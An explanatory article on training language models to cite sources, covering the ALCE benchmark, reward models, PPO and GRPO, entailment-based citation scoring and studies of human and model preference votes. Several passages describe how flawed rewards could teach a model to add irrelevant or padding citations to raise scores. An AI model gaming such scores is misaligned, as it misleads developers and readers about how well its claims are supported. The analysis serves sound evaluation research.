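# Separate rewards for answer quality and citation support when training language models

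## Answers with citations and the ways to reward them

An attributed answer is a language model's reply whose sentences cite passages that the model was given or retrieved, usually with bracketed numbers. Readers can open a cited passage and check the sentence against it. Language models leave some sentences uncited, and some of their citations point to passages that are irrelevant, or that are relevant but don't support the sentence. Developers can train a model to cite better with a reward, which is a score for all or part of an answer that training tries to increase. The reward can be a single score for the whole answer, or there can be separate scores for the answer's quality and for how well its citations support it. With separate scores, a program can judge large numbers of citations automatically, but the model then also learns from the program's mistakes.

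### The task

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common form of the task in a benchmark called ALCE. A search program first selects passages from a large collection, which holds 21 million passages from Wikipedia for two of the benchmark's three question sets and 899 million from the web for the third. Each passage is 100 words long, short enough for a person to check and for several to fit into one prompt. The model receives the question, usually five passages, and an instruction to cite them. The scoring program splits the model's answer into sentences, each of which may cite up to three passages.

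One of the benchmark's sample questions is when the US broke away from England. The question is ambiguous, so a complete answer needs two dates. The sample answer gives July 2, 1776 for the declaration of independence, citing passages 1 and 2, and September 3, 1783 for the Treaty of Paris, citing passage 3.

An answer with citations can go wrong in several ways at once. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, show a three-sentence answer from ChatGPT in which two sentences have no supporting citation and the third cites an irrelevant passage. The answer also misses the correct figure, 451,225, although two of the passages in the prompt contained it. The missing figure is a fault of content, while the citation faults each occur at a specific place in the text.

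Most systems retrieve sources before writing the answer, but some write the answer first and then look for sources. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text with traceable evidence. Retrieval came first in 58 percent of the approaches that drew on outside sources, and 62 percent of the studies placed citations in the running text. Only 45 percent of the studies trained a model; most relied on prompts. Few used reinforcement learning, but the survey's search ended in February 2025 and several projects have used it since.

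### From a preference label to a reward

A holistic preference label records that one whole answer is better than another, with no reason attached. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains how such labels become a reward. A person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number r for a question and an answer, and fit this reward model to the labels. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

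P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a probability of about 0.73. The training loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point, so training moves the scores towards the order people chose. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities or the loss. Once trained, the reward model can give a single new answer one overall score. A faulty citation lowers that score only as much as such faults influenced the people who compared the answers.

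### From a reward to a changed model

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use a reward. The model generates several answers to each question, often 10 to 30 by Lambert's account, sampled with enough randomness to differ. The reward model or another scorer ranks them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones just as they would on answers written by people. The common version keeps only the best answer to each question, so the reward affects training only through the ranking. Developers can also skip the training and show the best answer to the user, which is called best-of-N sampling. Gao and colleagues generated four ChatGPT answers per question and chose the one with the highest citation recall (the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support). On the ambiguous factual questions, average recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 percent, while the correctness score hardly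 changed. The same automatic measure picked and graded the answers, so the rise in recall alone would be weak evidence, but their human evaluation also found better citations.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward and learns from bad answers as well as good ones. The older standard method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes it for text. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and any token may receive a reward. A second network, the value model, estimates at each point how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the total reward that actually followed it minus this estimate. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the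 size of each update. Each token also receives a penalty, β · log(P_now / P_start), where P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the token and β sets the penalty's weight. Averaged over the model's output, the log ratio is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead, which does without the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025), a paper on rewriting search queries, gives the formula:

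advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a model reads a passage from a scientific paper, searches for the work cited there, and earns a reward of 1 if its final choice is right and 0 otherwise. It makes eight attempts per passage. If two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This form of GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned or lost the reward. It can keep the limit on updates and the KL penalty, as the objective in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for long factual answers.

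### What an entailment checker takes in and puts out

ALCE's citation scores come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a collection of NLI datasets. The premise is the cited passages joined together, and the hypothesis is the sentence from the answer. The model outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Suppose the passage reads "The Treaty of Paris, signed on September 3, 1783, ended the war." The sentence "The Treaty of Paris was signed in 1783" should get a 1. The sentence "Benjamin Franklin signed the Treaty of Paris" is true, but it should get a 0 because the passage doesn't mention Franklin. Since the model checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence, a false sentence can pass if the passage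 contains the same falsehood. ALCE uses these verdicts to compute citation recall and citation precision, which is the share of citations that help to support their sentence.

### Measure, place and source

Wu and colleagues called a reward fine-grained in two respects: it arrives after each segment of the text, and it comes from several reward models, each for one kind of error. Huang and colleagues applied both ideas to citations, but took their scores from automatic checks, whereas Wu and colleagues had trained reward models on errors marked by people. A comparison between "fine-grained" and "holistic" rewards may therefore involve up to three separate choices. The first is whether to score overall quality or to score correctness and citation support separately. The second is whether to give the reward at the end of the answer or at each sentence and citation. The third is who or what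 supplies the judgement, such as a person, a reward model fitted to people's preferences, or an automatic checker.

The independence question can illustrate the reward scheme of Huang and colleagues. In this example, the sentence on the declaration cites passages 1 and 2, which both support it. The sentence on the treaty gives the right date but cites passage 3, which in this version concerns something else. The key information list, which holds the short facts a complete answer should contain, consists of the two dates. Each item that passes its check earns 0.2, and each item that fails loses 0.2. The two dates together earn 0.4 at the end of the answer. The sentence on the declaration earns 0.2 at its last token, and its two citations earn 0.2 each at their closing brackets. The sentence on the treaty and its citation each lose 0.2, which brings the total to 0.6.

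Now change one choice at a time:

- *Place.* The final token receives the whole 0.6 and every other token receives nothing. The checks and their results are the same as before, but the penalty of 0.4 no longer falls on the treaty sentence and its citation.
- *Measure.* The correctness score drops out and the citation scores stay where they were, from the same checker. The total falls to 0.2, and a wrong date would no longer cost anything in itself.
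- *Source.* A person reads each sentence against its passages in place of the NLI model. The reward still scores the same qualities at the same tokens, though some verdicts may differ.

Scores called citation recall can also rest on different standards, depending on the judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to grade citations as giving full, partial or no support. Its instructions allow the top grade when the cited snippet supports "most information in the statement", whereas an NLI model is meant to give a 1 only if the premise supports the whole sentence.

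Wu and colleagues tested the effect of where rewards are placed in a text, using toxicity rather than citations. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model even by 2023 standards, to continue risky prompts harmlessly, with the Perspective toxicity detector as the scorer. One version received a single reward for the finished text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score of the text before that sentence minus the score after it. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added up, so the sum equals the reward for the finished text up to a constant, and the two versions differed only in the timing of the rewards. The version with sentence rewards reached an average worst-case toxicity of 0.081, against 0.130 for the other, and its text was also more fluent by the automatic measure. Placement can evidently matter even when the measure and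 source of the reward stay fixed, but the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so the size of the gain may not carry over to long cited answers.

Recent systems often score several qualities of an answer but combine the scores into one reward. *GenProve* (2026) trains a model to name, for each sentence, the source sentences behind it and whether it quotes, compresses or infers from them. It scores the output sentence by sentence against a reference answer, then combines the results into one reward for GRPO. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines a reward for finding the right answer with a citation-aware reward into a single number for a whole search session. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train an agent to write long research reports. A judge model scores the final report against a list of criteria, and the training adds smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

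| Training run | Measure | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, preference version | overall quality | end of answer | reward model fitted to people's preferences |
| Wu and colleagues, fine-grained version | relevance, factual accuracy, completeness | part-sentence, sentence, end of answer | reward models fitted to errors marked by people |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-grained version | correctness, citation recall, citation precision | end of answer, sentence, citation | string matching and an NLI model |
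| Huang and colleagues, holistic version | the same three, added up | end of answer | string matching and an NLI model |
| *GenProve* | content and provenance | whole answer | automatic comparison with a reference answer |
| *ATTRICITE* | right source found | end of the search | automatic comparison with the author's citation |

The word "holistic" describes two different baselines here. In the question-answering experiment of Wu and colleagues, it means a reward learned from preferences. The fine-grained alternative changes both what is measured and where in the text the reward is given, so the results don't show which change caused a difference. Huang and colleagues use no preferences in their holistic reward, which adds up the same three automatic scores as their fine-grained reward and gives the total at the last token. A win over this baseline is therefore evidence only about where to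 give the reward. Whether separate citation scores beat an overall preference label is a different question, and the answer depends first on how much such a label reveals about citations.

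## What an overall preference label says about citations

Suppose a judge compares two long answers with ten citations each and marks one answer as better. That label carries at most one bit of information, while recording whether each of the twenty citations supports its sentence can take twenty bits. The judge may also have chosen the answer for a reason unrelated to the citations, such as a clearer explanation or a fact that the other answer missed.

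### What a reward model can learn from comparisons

A simplified reward model makes the difficulty visible. Let the score of an answer be a weighted sum of features, r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the features are the answer's length in hundreds of words, its number of supporting citations and its number of faulty ones. With the Bradley-Terry loss, one training step on one comparison changes each weight by

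change in wₖ = η · (1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) · (xₖ(chosen) − xₖ(rejected)),

where η is the learning rate. If all weights start at zero, the middle factor is 0.5. Say the chosen answer is 200 words longer than the other and has one more supporting citation and one more faulty citation. With η = 0.1, the weight on length rises by 0.1 and the weights on supporting and faulty citations each rise by 0.05. The step has made faulty citations worth something, although the judge may have overlooked the fault or chosen the answer in spite of it.

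Further comparisons can correct the error only if judges penalise faulty citations and those citations don't always come with something judges like, such as extra detail. Real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, and training them raises the same problem of dividing credit among features.

The reward model also needs the sources as input to score citation support. Two identical answers can cite passage 3 for the same sentence, with a passage that supports it in one case and is about something else in the other. A reward model given only the question and the answer receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score. It can still learn that judges like many citations or a tidy reference list.

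### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems showed the quoted source text to both the judges and the reward model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer that refers to them. They gathered about 21,500 comparisons between answers and told the judges to look for relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. The judges could also record more detailed annotations, but training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good. People preferred the largest system's answers, chosen by best-of-64 sampling, to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. That figure measures overall preference, so it doesn't show how much the citations improved.

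*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that gave each answer with a verbatim quotation as evidence. Raters first marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred. The reward model learned to predict the preference and, through an additional term in its loss, the two marks, so its training used more of the raters' reasons than an overall preference label would capture. Raters judged 80 percent of the answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67 percent of the answers to a set of questions that called for explanations.

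GopherCite's format also made the judges' task easier. Each answer had only one piece of evidence to check, so an overall verdict was close to a verdict on the citation. Judges of long reports with dozens of citations don't have that advantage.

### Citations in votes on scientific answers

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined which features of citations correlate with winning a comparison. Most of their data came from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where a researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, two language models write cited answers from the same retrieved papers, and the researcher votes for one. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 votes in which both answers had citations and one answer clearly won. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of questions drawn from survey articles,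 with votes by annotators who held or were studying for doctorates. Voters in both collections could open the cited sources.

Hou and colleagues measured each answer's total number of citations and its source diversity. Source diversity is the Shannon entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources have an entropy of 2, and four citations to a single source have an entropy of 0. For SciArena, they also recorded the average age of the cited papers. For ResearchQA, they counted mismatches, which are citations in the text without an entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cites. They included the answer's length and the share of its content missing from the rival answer because both could affect the vote and vary with the citations.

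They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which extends the Bradley-Terry model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = Xβ + Zu.

P is the probability that the first answer wins. X holds the differences between the two answers in each feature, and β holds the effects that all comparisons share. The terms in Zu vary by group, such as the model that wrote the answer or the subject of the question. A strong model may win because it writes clearly and also happen to cite many sources. Including a separate term for each model's general strength makes the regression less likely to attribute those wins to the citations.

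The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in parentheses have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero.

| Judge and dataset | Source diversity | Citation count | Mismatched references | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, SciArena | +1.8 | −3.5 | not measured | (−1.2) |
| Llama, SciArena | +7.5 | −2.1 | not measured | +10.1 |
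| Gemma, SciArena | +5.2 | (+1.4) | not measured | +11.1 |
| Qwen, SciArena | +6.2 | (−0.4) | not measured | +9.4 |
| Skywork, SciArena | +7.0 | −12.8 | not measured | (0.0) |
| People, ResearchQA | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 | +21.4 |
| Llama, ResearchQA | +7.8 | (+0.7) | (+0.1) | +9.1 |
| Gemma, ResearchQA | +8.8 | (+1.5) | (−2.3) | +11.2 |
| Qwen, ResearchQA | (+4.4) | (−0.7) | (+0.4) | +5.9 |
| Skywork, ResearchQA | (+0.3) | (−2.3) | (+1.2) | (+2.0) |

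People tended to prefer answers with more diverse sources and fewer citations. The regression holds diversity fixed, so it compares answers such as one that cites four sources once each and one that cites the same four sources twice each. Both have the same diversity (an entropy of 2), but the second has twice as many citations. The result suggests that people disliked repeated citations, but it doesn't show that they wanted fewer sources. The age of the cited papers had no clear effect.

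The SciArena effects are small. The interval for diversity runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The ResearchQA effects are larger but less certain, because they rest on 169 comparisons, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression does not control for which model wrote which answer. If people generally preferred one model, and it also cited more varied sources, the estimated effect of diversity could reflect other differences between the models.

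### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human voters with language models, which are much cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, showing each pair in both orders. They told the models to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations". The models could not see the sources, so they could judge the use of citations only from the answer itself. All four are open-weight models from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

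On SciArena, all four models favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did. Skywork heavily penalised higher citation counts, which had little effect on Gemma's and Qwen's preferences. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer answers, while people showed no clear preference on length. In ResearchQA, people penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list by about 10 points per standard deviation, but none of the models showed a clear effect. This difference is the most telling because a judge can find the mismatches without opening a source.

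Hou and colleagues also altered the citations on purpose. In each ResearchQA pair they picked one answer at random and damaged its reference list, leaving the text and the citation numbers as they were. They tried four kinds of damage:

- They replaced the publication years with future years.
- They replaced the years with wrong past years.
- They shuffled the words within each title.
- They exchanged the web addresses among the references, so that titles and links no longer matched.

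Changing the years or shuffling the titles lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the judge and the damage, so the judges do respond to reference lists. But wrong past years lowered preference more than future years did with every judge, although only the future years are obviously impossible. Exchanging the addresses reduced it by just 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork. That damage may be the worst of the four for a reader who follows the links, since they now lead to the wrong documents.

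Reward models trained on votes by such judges would inherit these habits. The votes are also a poor substitute for human votes. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models as judges on 2,000 SciArena votes. The best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Whether people reward support

None of the predictors in Hou and colleagues' study measures whether a cited source supports the claim. Their regression can't distinguish an answer with ten sound citations from one with ten irrelevant ones if the two match in count, diversity and the other measured features. They also stress that their results are correlations and don't show that the features caused people's choices. A reward model can learn to rely on a feature that didn't influence the voters, as long as it correlates with winning.

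Other work on votes did measure support, with conflicting results. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 public votes on answers by language models with web search. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and label the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. For either supporting or irrelevant citations, a lead of one unit on the normalised scale gives an answer a 57 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal one. If a reward model learned this pattern, training against it could teach a language model to add irrelevant citations.

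Zhao and colleagues did a similar analysis of SciArena, using o4-mini to label the citations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. The votes therefore contained some information about support, but not much. An answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations wins about 54 percent of the time, and the coefficient for length was nearly as large, at 0.141.

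The voters are an obvious reason for the difference. SciArena's 102 initial voters were researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and each had an hour of training before voting. Anyone who accepted Search Arena's terms could vote there without logging in. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it is about something else, while a casual user would have to open the link to find out.

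SciArena also gives both models the same retrieved papers, whereas each system in Search Arena ran its own search. A system that searched more widely could cite more pages and give a fuller answer, and users may have voted for the fuller answer. Miroyan and colleagues note that citation count may correlate with accuracy and coverage, and they too describe their results as correlational. Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot, because the cited page covered a related topic or the claim differed only slightly from what the page said. Mistakes by the labelling model could make the difference even harder to detect.

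The studies' findings on citation count conflict less than they first appear to. Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of +0.209 for citation count, which they also describe as the number of cited sources. That is closer to what Hou and colleagues call diversity, which people liked in both of the datasets Hou and colleagues used. In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for count, +0.039, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect once they held diversity fixed. People may well like seeing more sources but dislike seeing the same ones cited repeatedly.

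An experiment could settle whether citation support itself sways people by showing them the same answer with sound citations and with irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues showed altered citations only to language models, and the two analyses of support relied on existing differences between answers.

### Where people want citations

A preference can be more informative when people are asked a more specific question. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. The researchers chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged for various problems and sorted them into eight categories, such as vague wording, doubtful claims and medical content. After they removed broken items, 2,596 pairs remained. When a medical sentence was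 paired with one from another category, people chose the medical sentence 57 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the other category.

Eleven language models answered the same question, and the best of them matched the human choice 62.7 percent of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, and the models may be closer to the best achievable score than they appear. The direction of their errors is more informative. People picked sentences with numbers 61.9 percent of the time. GPT-5 nearly matched that rate, but Mistral Small picked them 48 percent of the time. Most of the models also overvalued sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked as needing a citation. Llama 70B chose these 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for people. Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned this because their training data contains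 many such tags.

They then trained five of the models on about half of the human choices with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred option without a separate reward model. Average agreement rose by a relative 9 to 12 percent in three of the models and fell slightly in the other two. A model can learn from such preferences which sentences most need a citation, but it can't learn this from citation recall, which counts every sentence equally.

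### What a support check leaves out

An entailment checker will pass a sentence whether its source is a careful study or an anonymous post, as long as the source states the claim. People's votes can reflect the difference between such sources. With the number of citations held fixed, Miroyan and colleagues found that citing technical sites, community blogs and social media was associated with winning, and citing Wikipedia with losing. In one example, a user who asked about sports news chose an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section and had more recent information over one that cited Wikipedia, although a support check could pass both.

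However, which sources count as good in these votes depends on who is voting. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial search chatbots distrusted the blogs and media articles that the chatbots sometimes cited, whereas Search Arena's users tended to favour answers that cited blogs. Training on such labels therefore also rewards a model for citing the kinds of sources its voters prefer.

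Votes can reflect usefulness and tone as well as citation support. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 comparisons between o3 and other leading models and attributed o3's strength to its fuller explanations of the cited papers, precise terminology, clear structure and wider coverage. The answers that voters rejected often failed to address the question directly. Such an answer can still earn full marks for citation support if each of its sentences repeats something in a source.

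Hou and colleagues recommend that future preference collections use written criteria for judging citations and tools that show annotators the relevant parts of the sources. They also suggest giving language-model judges access to the sources. To apply such criteria in full, a person has to read the source behind every citation. An entailment checker automates this step.

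## How an entailment checker scores citation recall and precision

ALCE computes citation recall and citation precision from the yes-or-no verdicts of TRUE, the NLI model introduced above.

### The TRUE model

TRUE is named after a benchmark in which Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compared 12 automatic checkers on 11 datasets of texts that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. One of the best checkers was T5-11B, a language model they had fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI, a collection of premises and hypotheses written to mislead earlier models. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 81.5 out of 100 on nine of the datasets. An area of 81.5 means that, given one consistent and one inconsistent text, the checker scores the consistent one higher 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

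ALCE uses a sibling of that model with different training data. The model card, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six datasets in place of Adversarial NLI. SNLI and MNLI are general collections of premises and hypotheses, and SciTail comes from science questions. The other three bear more directly on citations:

- FEVER pairs claims that people wrote with evidence from Wikipedia, which may support a claim, refute it or leave it open.
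- VitaminC uses revisions of Wikipedia pages. A typical claim agrees with the page before the revision and conflicts with it afterwards, or the reverse, so a small change in the evidence flips the correct verdict.
- PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, some of which differ in meaning because two words have changed places.

The original model scored 81.5, but the one in ALCE may not do as well. FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS are also part of the TRUE benchmark, so they aren't an independent test of a model trained on them. Honovich and colleagues used the original model's probability of entailment as a score, while ALCE uses only a yes-or-no output from its model, so a narrow yes counts as much as a certain one.

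Honovich and colleagues also found that the best checkers became less accurate when the source was longer than 200 words. Three ALCE passages total about 300 words, so a sentence with three citations falls into that range. The decline was modest, and their T5 model still scored above 82.5 on sources longer than 500 words. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) still uses this checker, T5-11B trained on the same six datasets, as its entailment baseline, but does not claim that it represents NLI systems in general.

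### Citation recall

ALCE first discards everything after the answer's first line break, because some 2023 models wrote irrelevant text there. If a current model wrote several paragraphs, this step would leave only the first to score. The program then splits the remaining text into sentences, records the citation numbers in each, and removes the numbers from the text. If the answer is a list, such as an actor's films, each item counts as a sentence.

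Each premise joins the titles and texts of all the cited passages. Write C for the set of passages that sentence s cites, and φ(C, s) for TRUE's verdict on them:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

citation recall = (recall(s₁) + … + recall(sₙ)) / n

Joining the passages lets a sentence combine facts from several sources. Recall gives no partial credit, so a sentence that states two facts should score 0 if its sources support only one. Splitting the facts into two sentences with the same citations should raise the average recall to 1/2, so the way a model divides its text into sentences affects the score.

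### Citation precision

Recall gives no information about which of several citations did the work. For precision, the program tests each citation separately. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- (a) φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone.
- (b) φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the remaining passages still support it.

A citation is precise if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is then

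citation precision = number of precise citations / number of citations.

Without the requirement that the sentence have a recall of 1, a sentence that cites two unrelated passages would have two precise citations. Neither passage supports the sentence alone, so condition (a) holds for each. Condition (b) fails for each, because the other passage doesn't support the sentence either.

A helper function in *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py*, a scoring file hosted on Hugging Face, omits the requirement when a sentence has two or more citations, although the file's main scoring function includes it. A model trained with the helper function as a reward could raise its precision by adding a second useless citation to an unsupported sentence.

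The requirement also means that one error by the checker can lower both recall and precision. If TRUE wrongly classifies a sentence with three sound citations as unsupported, the sentence scores zero for recall and all three citations count as imprecise.

### A worked example

Take a three-sentence answer to the question of when the US broke away from England:

1. "The United States declared independence in July 1776" cites passage 1, which supports it.
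2. "The Treaty of Paris ended the war in September 1783" cites passages 2 and 3. Passage 2 supports the whole sentence, and passage 3 is about decolonization in Africa.
3. "Britain recognised the new country in that treaty" has no citation.

If TRUE makes no mistakes, the checks run as follows.

| Sentence | Premise | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passage 1 | 1 | sentence supported, citation precise |
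| 2 | passages 2 and 3 | 1 | sentence supported |
| 2 | passage 2 | 1 | citation of passage 2 precise |
| 2 | passage 3 | 0 | condition (a) holds for passage 3 |
| 2 | passage 2, after removing passage 3 | 1 | condition (b) holds, so passage 3 is irrelevant |
| 3 | none | no check | sentence unsupported |

Two of the three sentences are supported, so citation recall is 2/3. Two of the three citations are precise, so citation precision is also 2/3.

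Recall and precision are both 2/3 here by coincidence, and the model would have to make different changes to raise each one. Dropping the citation of passage 3 raises precision to 1 and leaves recall at 2/3. Adding a citation of passage 2 to the third sentence raises recall to 1 and precision to 3/4 if the passage mentions Britain's recognition. If it doesn't, recall stays at 2/3 and precision falls to 1/2. Deleting the third sentence also raises recall to 1, but it makes the answer less informative.

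The program computes both scores for each answer and averages them over all answers, so a two-sentence answer counts as much as a ten-sentence one. RPI's *run_eli5_eval.py*, a public script that follows ALCE's procedure, gives an answer without citations a precision of 0. If a sentence cites passage 7 when the prompt contained only five passages, the script gives the sentence a recall of 0 but leaves its citations out of the precision count. An invented passage number therefore lowers the scores less than a real but irrelevant one. The script also ignores any citations after the third in a sentence.

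### When a sentence has several citations

The precision test accepts citations that support a sentence only in combination, which a stricter test might reject. Suppose the sentence is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1783", and one passage gives only the place while another gives only the year. Neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported. Condition (b) therefore fails for both citations, so both count as precise.

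Suppose that each of two passages gives both the place and the year. Condition (a) fails for both, so again both count as precise, although the reader needs only one. Gao and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim such as medical advice. They nevertheless prompted the models to cite only as many passages as the sentence needed, so a model could go against the prompt by citing extra passages like these without losing precision.

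The test wrongly marks a passage as irrelevant when the passage supports only part of a sentence and other passages already cover that part. For example, the first case could include a third passage, so that A and C each give the place and B gives the year. C doesn't support the sentence alone, and A and B support it without C, so the test marks C as irrelevant. A reader would probably disagree, since C confirms half of the sentence.

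In this case the test also marks A as irrelevant, because B and C support the sentence without it. Only B counts as precise, so the precision of the three citations is 1/3. If the model dropped both A and C, the sentence would no longer have full support. An error-free checker would give the same result, because the test uses only yes-or-no verdicts and has no category for partial support.

Gao and colleagues knew about this problem and described an alternative from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023). *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* used human judges to assess the citations of commercial search products. Under its rule, a citation is precise if it fully supports the sentence, or if it partly supports the sentence, all the citations together fully support it, and no single citation does so alone. Gao and colleagues used a different standard for their human annotators, who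 accepted any citation that at least partly supported a fully supported sentence. The table compares the three standards.

| Citation being judged | ALCE's automatic test | ALCE's annotators | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two passages that support the sentence only together | precise | precise | precise |
| One of two passages that each support it alone | precise | precise | precise |
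| Gives partial support that a sufficient pair already covers | irrelevant | precise | precise |
| Gives partial support beside one sufficient passage | irrelevant | precise | not precise |
| Adds nothing beside one sufficient passage | irrelevant | not precise | not precise |

In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no model that could detect partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Evaluators have since given this task to newer language models. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a shared evaluation, run with the US standards institute NIST, in which human assessors and the language model GPT-OSS 120B grade how well each cited passage supports its sentence. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

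This gives passage C half credit, but it also penalizes the simplest case of joint support. If one passage has only the place and another has only the year, each would earn 0.5, even though the sentence needs both. ALCE gives both full credit. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) also uses three grades, but its judge model grades all the cited text together when measuring recall, so passages can still support a sentence jointly.

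### Agreement with human annotators

To validate the scores, Gao and colleagues sampled 100 examples from two of ALCE's question sets, the ambiguous factual questions and the open-ended "how" and "why" questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, with and without selecting among several candidate answers, and from Vicuna-13B, an open model. Paid annotators read each sentence with all its cited passages and marked whether the passages fully supported it. They also judged whether each citation on its own gave full, partial or no support.

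| | Sentences (recall) | Citations (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE's verdict matched the annotators' | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Faults that ALCE detected | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| ALCE's fault verdicts that were right | 84.2% | 66.1% |

A fault is an insufficiently supported sentence in the recall column and an irrelevant citation in the precision column. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

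κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The formula implies that, with two possible verdicts, chance agreement was about 51 percent for sentences and 53 percent for citations. Recall and precision are both clearly better than chance, but precision is weaker. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked irrelevant, partly because they allowed partly supporting citations that the automatic test rejects by design.

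Errors on single sentences largely cancel out in the averages. On the ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7 percent when scored by annotators and 75.3 percent when scored by ALCE. On the open-ended questions, Vicuna's was 13.4 and 13.6 percent. The figures in the table imply that, out of 100 sentences, TRUE passed about eight that people rejected and rejected about seven that people accepted. ALCE can therefore rank systems well even though it misjudges about one sentence in seven. ALCE and the annotators agreed less on answers that had already been selected using TRUE.

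Checker errors that cancel out in an average score matter more in training, because each reward applies to a particular answer, or even a particular citation, and a wrong verdict pushes the model in the wrong direction. Random errors would mostly add noise, but errors that recur with certain kinds of sentences or citations, such as rejecting passages that give partial support, can teach the model a habit.

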